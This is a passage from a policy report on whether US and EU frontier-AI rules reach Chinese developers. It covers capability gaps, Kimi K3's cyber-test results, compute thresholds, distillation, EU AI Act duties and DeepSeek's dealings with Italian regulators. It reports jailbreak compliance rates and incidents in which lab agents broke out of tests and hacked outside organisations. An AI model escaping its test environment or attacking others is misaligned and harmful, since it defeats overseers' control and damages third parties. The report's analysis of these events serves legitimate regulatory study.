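DeepSeek's estimate appears in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*, and the British estimate in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The cyber figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the November scores are from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

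Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A developer can train on material that resembles a published benchmark, perhaps unintentionally. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test.

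A small difference in scores can also hide a larger difference in ability when both models are near the top of a scale. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 3% below Anthropic's but lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's did. The gap looks wider on Artificial Analysis because its tasks are harder and even the best model falls well short of full marks.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that converting a score into months of lag also requires choosing what to measure from. Suppose a Chinese model scores 46, the best American model eight months ago scored 44, and the best five months ago scored 49. Measuring from the weaker American model gives a lag of eight months, and measuring from the stronger one gives five. CAISI and others fit a smooth trend through the scores, which usually gives something in between.

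How far Chinese models trail also depends on when they are measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but that it had fallen to ninth by September as American companies released new models. Epoch puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, but the gap has ranged from four months to 14.

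CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government agency, may have a political agenda. That is possible, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and Tveit Ihle's private tests showed a gap at least as large. For a regulator concerned with cyberattacks and other hard, multi-step tasks, a lag of six to nine months is a better working figure than LiveBench's 3%.

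### Safety tests and published frameworks

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published the results on July 23, 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests in detail.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

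The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate is right, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for the rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

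K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with either task. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

Earlier Chinese models also refused harmful requests less often. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It also cites an independent assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American models did. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on them, but both findings come from outside testers.

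Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, according to Anthropic, and none covered those weapons. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that called for a frontier safety policy, but it was not among the twelve companies METR counted as having one in December 2025. Chinese developers may test more than they publish, and China has its own safety rules, but outsiders have little basis for judging how these companies would handle a dangerous model.

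### Which companies the rules would cover

| Company | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Over $1 billion on AI in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Tencent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| ByteDance | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| Baidu | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | Near the line | Unknown | Unknown |
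| Moonshot | Probably not | Very probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Probably not | Near the line | Probably, for 2026 | Probably |
| MiniMax | Unknown | Unknown | No, on its 2025 sales | Unknown |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would probably not cover the three labs with the best-known models, because none seems to have reached 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 could rank third in the world and complete a simulated network attack without bringing Moonshot under any of these laws. The laws might cover the conglomerates, but a regulator would need their compute figures to know.

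A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Moonshot and probably Alibaba. Whether it covered DeepSeek and Z.ai would depend on details such as how much reinforcement learning they did, and these could easily change the compute estimates by less than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

Z.ai is the only one of the four labs whose recent public revenue figures are large enough to matter. At a rate of $1 billion a year, it would have earned about $500 million from July to December 2026 alone, so it should pass the states' revenue test on January 1, 2027. Its share prospectus reported research costs of about $530 million for 2024 and the first half of 2025 combined. If it kept spending at its rate from the first half of 2025, its total since the start of 2024 passed $1 billion around the summer of 2026, although the FRONTIER Act might not count money spent inside China.

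Whether the regime covers DeepSeek and Moonshot may depend on their affiliates' revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's income should count towards DeepSeek's revenue. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in 2024, though later investors have presumably reduced that share. If Alibaba still owned more than 25% of the voting shares, a banking-style test of control would add all of Alibaba's revenue to Moonshot's, while a 50% test would add none.

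Alibaba would very likely meet the test in Anthropic's June proposal, which pairs the lower compute threshold with either revenue or research spending. Z.ai would too if its compute passed 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot has passed the compute threshold but could still fall outside the test because it publishes neither its revenue nor its research budget.

### Capability without the compute

Chinese developers have two ways to get more from their compute. One is ordinary research. Moonshot AI says changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If so, a K3 run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods.

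The other is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026) reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against DeepSeek, according to Liu's *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (2026). On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports.

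These accusers have commercial or national interests in the matter, and the public can't see the account records. But the method is cheap enough to be plausible. Suppose each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, or 17 billion in all. Training a model of K3's size on them once would take:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 1/900 of the EU's threshold and 1/9,000 of California's. The exchanges could contain worked examples of programming and planning that Anthropic used far more compute to teach Claude to produce, and no compute threshold would account for the difference.

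A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, but Moonshot could not calculate its total because Claude's is secret. A university that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers would also inherit Claude's total and might count as a frontier developer. A more sensible law would treat distillation as a reason to test a model, whatever its compute.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than American models. This is plausible because the American models on sale refuse most requests to write an attack, so their answers contain few examples to copy. If so, a Chinese lab's dangerous abilities may lag further behind those of American models than its general abilities do. American companies are also getting better at blocking distillation. Ahmed expects this, along with tighter limits on renting chips,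 to widen the gap, perhaps to nine months.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most frontier rules rely on the developer still controlling its model, so that it can add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model after an incident. These measures don't work once thousands of other people have copies of an open-weight model on their own machines.

A regulator could have acted on Kimi K3 between the start of sales and the release of its weights. Moonshot began selling access on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the two government institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent hacking. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. No American law gave either institute the power to ask for a delay, and it isn't clear that a delay was needed, since K3 was much weaker than models already on sale. But if a more dangerous model followed the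 same timetable, a regulator would have 11 days to test it, decide whether to seek a delay and persuade a company in Beijing to agree.

After that, anyone could run K3 on rented servers, as with Amazon's Ergo. The model takes roughly 1.4 terabytes at about four bits per parameter.

K3's licence gives Moonshot some control, but for commercial purposes. According to 许, a company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. A product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. 许 describes no power to stop dangerous uses, and a criminal would ignore the licence anyway.

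The agreements could still help a regulator. If an American cloud company signs one, Moonshot is doing business with an American customer, which makes it harder to argue that the company merely posted files on a website. Moonshot would also have a list of its biggest hosts, and a law could require it to warn them about a serious flaw.

Some Chinese developers are now keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A closed Chinese model is easier to regulate than an open one, because foreign customers reach it through the developer's servers or a licensed host. The Chinese government can also get privileged access to it, which worries American officials more than it would worry a regulator concerned only with catastrophic misuse.

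### Would rules for American companies help China?

After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks argued that the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. The argument is that Chinese labs are only months behind, that safety rules take time and money, and that rules binding only American companies will let China overtake them. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who called China's progress a potential "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthens their case against regulation.

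How much a rule slows a company depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework delays nothing, but a mandatory wait could matter a great deal. Suppose American labs produced two new generations of models a year and the law delayed each by two months. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, a seven-month American lead would disappear in 21 months.

Chinese labs might not keep that pace, however, because a slower frontier would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much further behind they would be without American work to follow suggests the effect could be large. A pause long enough for China to take the lead is a more serious danger than a short delay, because Chinese labs would then have to advance the frontier themselves, and nobody knows how fast they could.

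The blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a price on safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025. He reasoned as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years.
2. Testing for dangerous abilities might cost a large lab $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected a GPT-6 training run to cost.
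3. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real figure to about 1%.
4. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1%.

A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, these gains would make up for a 2% loss of compute in about four days.

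His second step now looks wrong for a single model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than $70 million would buy at Heim and Koessler's prices, so spending $25 million to test one would add more than a third to its compute cost. The estimate works better for a company's whole budget. For OpenAI, $25 million is 0.13% of its 2025 research and development spending. For a lab with a $200 million research budget, it would be 12.5%, which is a good reason to keep some size test.

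The tenfold advantage also depends on export controls. Alexander cited projections that selling advanced American chips to China could cut it to about twofold. In May 2026 Anthropic cited a study that put the advantage at about 11 times if the United States tightened its restrictions, so the figure has held up reasonably well. But a tenfold lead in compute has produced a lead of only six to nine months in models, which is less than the one to two years he estimated, although still far more than four days.

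His figure of 1% or 2% is therefore believable for the largest companies under laws like SB 53, but it is little help in estimating the effect of a rule that makes them wait. He also points out that safety rules can protect the lead, because SB 53 makes large developers explain how they secure their unreleased weights, and a stolen model would save a Chinese lab more time than an American lab would lose to any audit.

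Dario Amodei takes the danger of China taking the lead in AI more seriously than Alexander's figures would justify. In September 2026 he wrote that any slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). In November he replied to the competition argument that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down (summarised by Mowshowitz on thezvi). He supported the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first.

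Amodei's reply relies on export controls continuing to work. Some evidence suggests they do. According to Investor.bg, DeepSeek admitted in April that a shortage of computing power severely limited how many customers V4 Pro could serve. But DeepSeek runs V4 on Huawei chips, and Moonshot trained K3 despite the controls. Amodei's company would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

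Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, has a different objection, which is that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. If they always want a larger lead, they will never slow down. She also doubts that China has hidden advantages that would let it pull ahead. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for its lack of advanced chips.

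The claim that safety rules bind only American companies also stems partly from how legislators drafted the rules. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act contain no exemption for Chinese developers, who fall outside them mainly because of the compute threshold. A lower threshold would cover Moonshot and Alibaba as well as Anthropic. Enforcing the rules against Chinese companies would be harder, but failing to do so would put American companies at little disadvantage if compliance adds only 1% or 2% to their costs.

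### When to cover them

The main argument for covering Chinese developers from the start is that they release models with open weights. A regulator has to act before the weights are released, and it can't do so if the law doesn't yet apply. Equal treatment would also answer the complaint that the rules favour China. But officials could spend years pursuing a company they can't fine while paying less attention to a more capable domestic model.

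Waiting to cover Chinese developers would let a new regulator begin with the companies at the frontier, whose models are likely to show dangerous abilities first. But with a lag of six to nine months, a dangerous ability that appeared in an American model in January could appear in a Chinese one between July and October, which is too soon for legislators to pass a new law in response. If they want to add Chinese developers later, they should write the trigger into the original statute, for example by extending coverage to any model that performs nearly as well as a covered model in a government test.

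Covering Chinese developers only when they sell in the market is the easiest option to enforce, because they could lose customers if they don't comply. Z.ai, with $1 billion in annualised revenue and shareholders to satisfy, might well file a framework to keep its foreign business. But a rule limited to sales would miss free downloads, which nobody can reverse. It would also give developers a reason to publish their weights and let others sell the models.

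Legislators could close that gap by treating the publication of weights as entering the market, as New York's definition of deployment already does. The duties would then begin with a sale or a release, wherever the developer is based. A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented and published its results a week after the preview came out.

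## The EU AI Act and providers based outside the Union

The EU's AI Act can cover a developer based anywhere once its model is on the EU market. The Act has no revenue or spending test, and its main compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. It therefore very probably covers Moonshot, which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would probably not cover. Unlike the American laws, it requires most foreign developers to appoint a local representative.

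### Placing a model on the market

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as selling access online, putting the model into a chatbot and uploading its weights to a public site for download.

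Under the Commission's guidelines, a lab in Hangzhou that posts weights where Europeans can download them has entered the EU market. California would have to show that the release had a substantial effect in the state before regulating it. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, and a lab could argue that giving a model away isn't a commercial activity. That argument would be weak for Moonshot, which also sells access to the models it gives away.

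A developer can also enter the EU market through another company's product. Suppose a Chinese lab supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into software that it sells in France. The Commission treats the lab as the model's provider unless the lab has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the Commission treats the Singaporean firm as the provider instead.

The duties depend on training compute:

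| Training compute | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose model, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

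Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from models as capable as the most advanced ones. Every Chinese model in Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 passed the lower threshold, and the smallest, DeepSeek-V3, reached 34 times that level.

Under the Act, a lab with no income that releases a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the same kinds of duties as Google. But if Safe Superintelligence trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and kept it in-house, it would probably have no duties. California's law, by contrast, applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans a release, but exempts companies with little revenue from most of its requirements.

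### Notification and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Labs plan large runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The provider must report the total to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated.

The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. It can't cite its safeguards to support this argument, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Moonshot could point to Kimi K3's weak results in the British and American hacking tests, although K3 ranked third in the world when it was released.

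The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That presumption suits a paid service better than an open-weight model, which people can download without registering. But designation lets the Commission cover a capable distilled model with a low compute total, and the American laws have no equivalent.

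The Commission can raise or lower the threshold itself. In a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold would catch too many older models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

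Anthropic's disclosure in December is a good reason not to raise the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, or to any Chinese model with a published estimate of its training compute. Erben and colleagues would have the Commission designate dangerous models below the threshold, but it would then have to make a separate case for each one.

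### The representative and the open-source exemption

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it by written mandate before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market (RGPD, *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). European data-protection and online-platform laws have similar requirements (Friedl, 2025).

The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Office can address the representative instead of the provider, so it doesn't have to deliver legal papers to a company in Beijing. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the Office why. But the fines for breaking the model rules fall on the provider, so the Commission can't collect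 them by seizing the representative's assets.

Providers of some open-source models don't need a representative or the two sets of documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The model's licence must let anyone use, change and share it without paying.

Many open-weight models fall outside the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission treats either a separate commercial licence or a limit based on scale as a restriction that ends the exemption, so Kimi K3's licence doesn't qualify.

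The open-source exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. Its main justification is that an open model already gives the public much of the information that would be in the documentation. But published weights don't show whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with weapons, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer didn't.

A small difference in compute could therefore decide whether a lab near the threshold needs a representative. If DeepSeek V4 Pro fell just short of 10^25 FLOP and its licence qualified for the open-source exemption, the Commission would have no representative to ask about the compute estimate.

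### A Chinese model in a European product

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and posts the weights on a public site. A company in Munich downloads them and builds the model into customer-service software.

The lab is the model's provider and must meet the full set of duties, including notification and appointing a representative. The site that hosts the files is not the provider. The Munich company is the provider of an AI system, the Act's term for the finished product, and must meet the duties for that product, such as making sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If it sold the software for a high-risk use such as hiring, stricter rules would apply from December 2027.

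The answer changes with the facts:

| Situation | The Chinese lab owes | The Munich company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Model over 10^25 FLOP, used as downloaded | All model duties, including those for systemic risk | Product duties |
| Model under 10^25 FLOP with a qualifying open licence | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Product duties |
| Model over 10^25 FLOP, retrained in Munich with more than a third of its original compute | All duties for the original model | Product duties, and systemic-risk duties for its modified version |
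| Lab clearly excludes the EU | Probably nothing | Product duties, and probably the model duties too |

In this example, a third of the original compute is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the company can't find out or estimate the lab's total, the Commission uses 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either amount.

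Under the last row of the table, a small European company that overlooked a licence clause excluding the EU might become responsible for evaluating a model it could never have trained. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, a model released in 2024, had such a clause. However, the guidelines discuss exclusion only for models first supplied outside the EU, and a court might give the clause little weight if the lab left the files available to download in Europe.

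In the basic case, the Act gives the safety duties to the company that knows the model best, but the Commission may be unable to enforce them against that company. The Munich company can complain to the AI Office if the lab provides no documentation, but the guidelines do not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

European companies have strong reasons to use Chinese models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) ("the EU's 'conditional need'") reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software under a wider partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba could lose a large customer by ignoring the Commission, whereas a lab that only publishes weights has much less to lose.

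### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives these positions:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
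| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta and every Chinese developer |

Meta objected that the code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI described the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Both must still comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission how it meets each duty, and can expect more requests for information. Signing can also reduce a fine.

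Meta also stayed out of the earlier code, so the absence of Chinese developers from it might not mean much on its own. However, Meta signed a later code on labelling AI-generated content, and Chinese model developers did not. Lenovo was the only Chinese company Huxiu found among that code's roughly 190 signatories. Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers are caught between the EU's demands and possible Chinese limits on exporting advanced models.

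No Chinese developer is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a model or appointed a representative under the AI Act. This is weak evidence that none has. A representative has to show its mandate to the AI Office only on request, so a company could comply without the public finding out.

### The new powers and their first use

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. A regulation adopted in July lets it examine models through online access or source code and appoint independent experts, according to Sorainen (2026). Before August, the Commission depended on providers' voluntary cooperation. The IAPP reported that in the spring it was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, after OpenAI had offered access to a new model.

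A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. On the revenue figures given earlier, the maximum would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Alibaba.

For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the duties (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). This later deadline applies to DeepSeek-V3, the model Floxy uses, but not to Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

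The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission has not named any of them.

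*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is about one person for each company in the larger set of requests, so the Commission can't examine all those companies closely at once. The Commission was planning to add 38 people to the AI Office (Fortune, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how far the power to withdraw a model extends. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to fine. The Commission's guidelines, however, list recalling a model among the measures it can request. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the request goes to the provider and the main penalty for refusing is a fine. If a Chinese developer ignored both the request and the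 fine, the model's weights would stay online.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the labs had changed their risk assessments. It received their answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* ("Europe will investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after the agents' hacks").

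Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the plans who say formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked for information and is assessing the replies.

Any case under the Act would have to address its exemption for research, testing and development on models that have not yet reached the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters had planned trials in mind, not an agent's escape.

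The Commission could avoid the problem for models that were already on sale, because its guidelines count a model's life cycle from the main training run and require the provider to manage risks from then on. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the Commission would need another argument for that model.

It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The guidelines support this when the internal use is essential to a product or service for others. Using a model to write the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but testing a model's hacking ability fits less well.

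Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI") reports a different theory from a Commission official, who told the publication that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This theory is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, though it has some appeal because the harm is real whatever the model's commercial status. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and breaking into a company's servers isn't supply. The theory would also start the duty to assess risks only after the accident that the assessment should have prevented.

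Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says deciding case by case doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Act changed if the exemption covers these incidents. An amendment that started the safety duties with the main training run would be clearer than either of the Commission's theories. It would also cover a lab with nothing on the market if the lab had some other connection with the EU.

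### Checking a foreign provider's compute

A provider can report too little training compute or fail to report a run at all. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates, one from the chips and one from the model's parameters and data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Comparing the two would catch careless errors more easily than fraud. A lab that had used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP could report a third of its tokens and a third of its chip-hours, and both estimates would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

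Open weights make part of this check easier, because anyone can count the parameters. For Kimi K3, the Commission would still need to know how many tokens Moonshot used in training and how much reinforcement learning it added. The Commission can demand the records and fine a company that refuses, but it can't easily tell whether the records are true.

Cloud companies' rental records could help, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives the Commission a clear right to this information. If a Chinese lab trains in its own data centre, the Commission would probably need Beijing's help.

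Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters. The study cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. That line would be too high for this purpose. The 5,000 Hopper-class chips assumed earlier for Moonshot have a combined peak of about 5 × 10^18, a twentieth of the reporting level. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would reach the EU's threshold in:

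10^25 ÷ (5,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

Another method is to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This is unreliable because a lab that used distillation or better algorithms would look as if it had hidden a large training run. Whistleblowers could give more direct evidence, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them, but EU law can do little to protect an employee in China from retaliation.

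The Commission can download and test an open-weight model, then designate it based on its abilities. This is more practical because the Commission doesn't need to prove how much compute the developer used. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without the developer's help, although designation would also require a formal decision. A closed model would be harder to test because the provider could limit or block the Commission's access.

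### Objections from Washington

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. When the Commission approved the Code of Practice in August 2025, his administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

TechInformed reports that EU sources said in July that companies could refuse the code if they showed compliance in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest" (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). She also says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control.

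The Act's thresholds apply equally to American companies, Mistral in Paris and Moonshot in Beijing. Some companies that refused to sign the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, have kept selling in Europe. Companies were still under pressure to sign, because refusing brings closer scrutiny and can mean a higher fine.

The American complaint is stronger on enforcement. The first two companies under formal investigation are both American, and both had signed the code and reported their incidents to the Commission before the public knew. Starting with them is reasonable because they make the most capable models and the incidents were serious. But if the Commission pursues only companies that answer its letters, developers will learn that ignoring them is safer.

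The US government also interfered with the European market in June, when its order against Anthropic cut European customers off from Claude Fable 5 overnight. Huxiu reports that French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump at that month's G7 summit that such shutdowns would hurt both European users and the AI companies. The shutdown also encouraged European companies to try Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely. That gives the Commission more reason to make Chinese providers comply, but by early December it had announced no formal case against any of them.

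## DeepSeek and the regulators who tried to reach it from abroad

Other authorities began acting against DeepSeek in January 2025, well before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. They were worried about users' privacy and the security of government data, and none of them asked whether DeepSeek's models could help cause a catastrophe. Their cases are still useful evidence of how a Chinese AI lab responds to a foreign regulator's demands.

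### Italy's order and DeepSeek's reply

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its release in January 2025. After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, Italy's data-protection authority (the Garante) asked the company on January 28 what personal data it collected, why, and where it stored the data. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

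DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ("order of 30 January 2025") rejects this argument. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU that offers a service to people inside it, and registered users in Italy could still log in through DeepSeek's website.

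The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It found that the company had, among other violations, told users too little, stored their data in China without the required safeguards, and failed to appoint a representative in the EU. Disobeying the order could bring fines and a criminal penalty. But the Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek's two companies in China and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the site. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app, so the order's practical effect depended on whether the company chose to close its website to people in Italy.

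DeepSeek cooperated more with a second Italian authority, the competition regulator AGCM, which was investigating whether the company did enough to warn users that its chatbot could give false answers. In September 2025 a Milan law firm filed DeepSeek's proposed commitments, which appear in AGCM's *PS12942* (2025). AGCM accepted them on December 16, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies in the three cases had 120 days to carry out their commitments or risk fines.

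AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), published in April, says that users now see a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing false answers. AGCM closed the case without finding that the company had broken the law. In less than eight months, DeepSeek had gone from denying that it operated in Italy to negotiating with an Italian regulator, though AGCM had asked for much less than the Garante had.

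### South Korea's 72-day suspension

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea from the start. In February 2025 it appointed legal representatives there and acknowledged that it had not fully considered the country's privacy rules, BusinessWorld reports. New downloads stopped on February 15, but the website stayed available while South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated.

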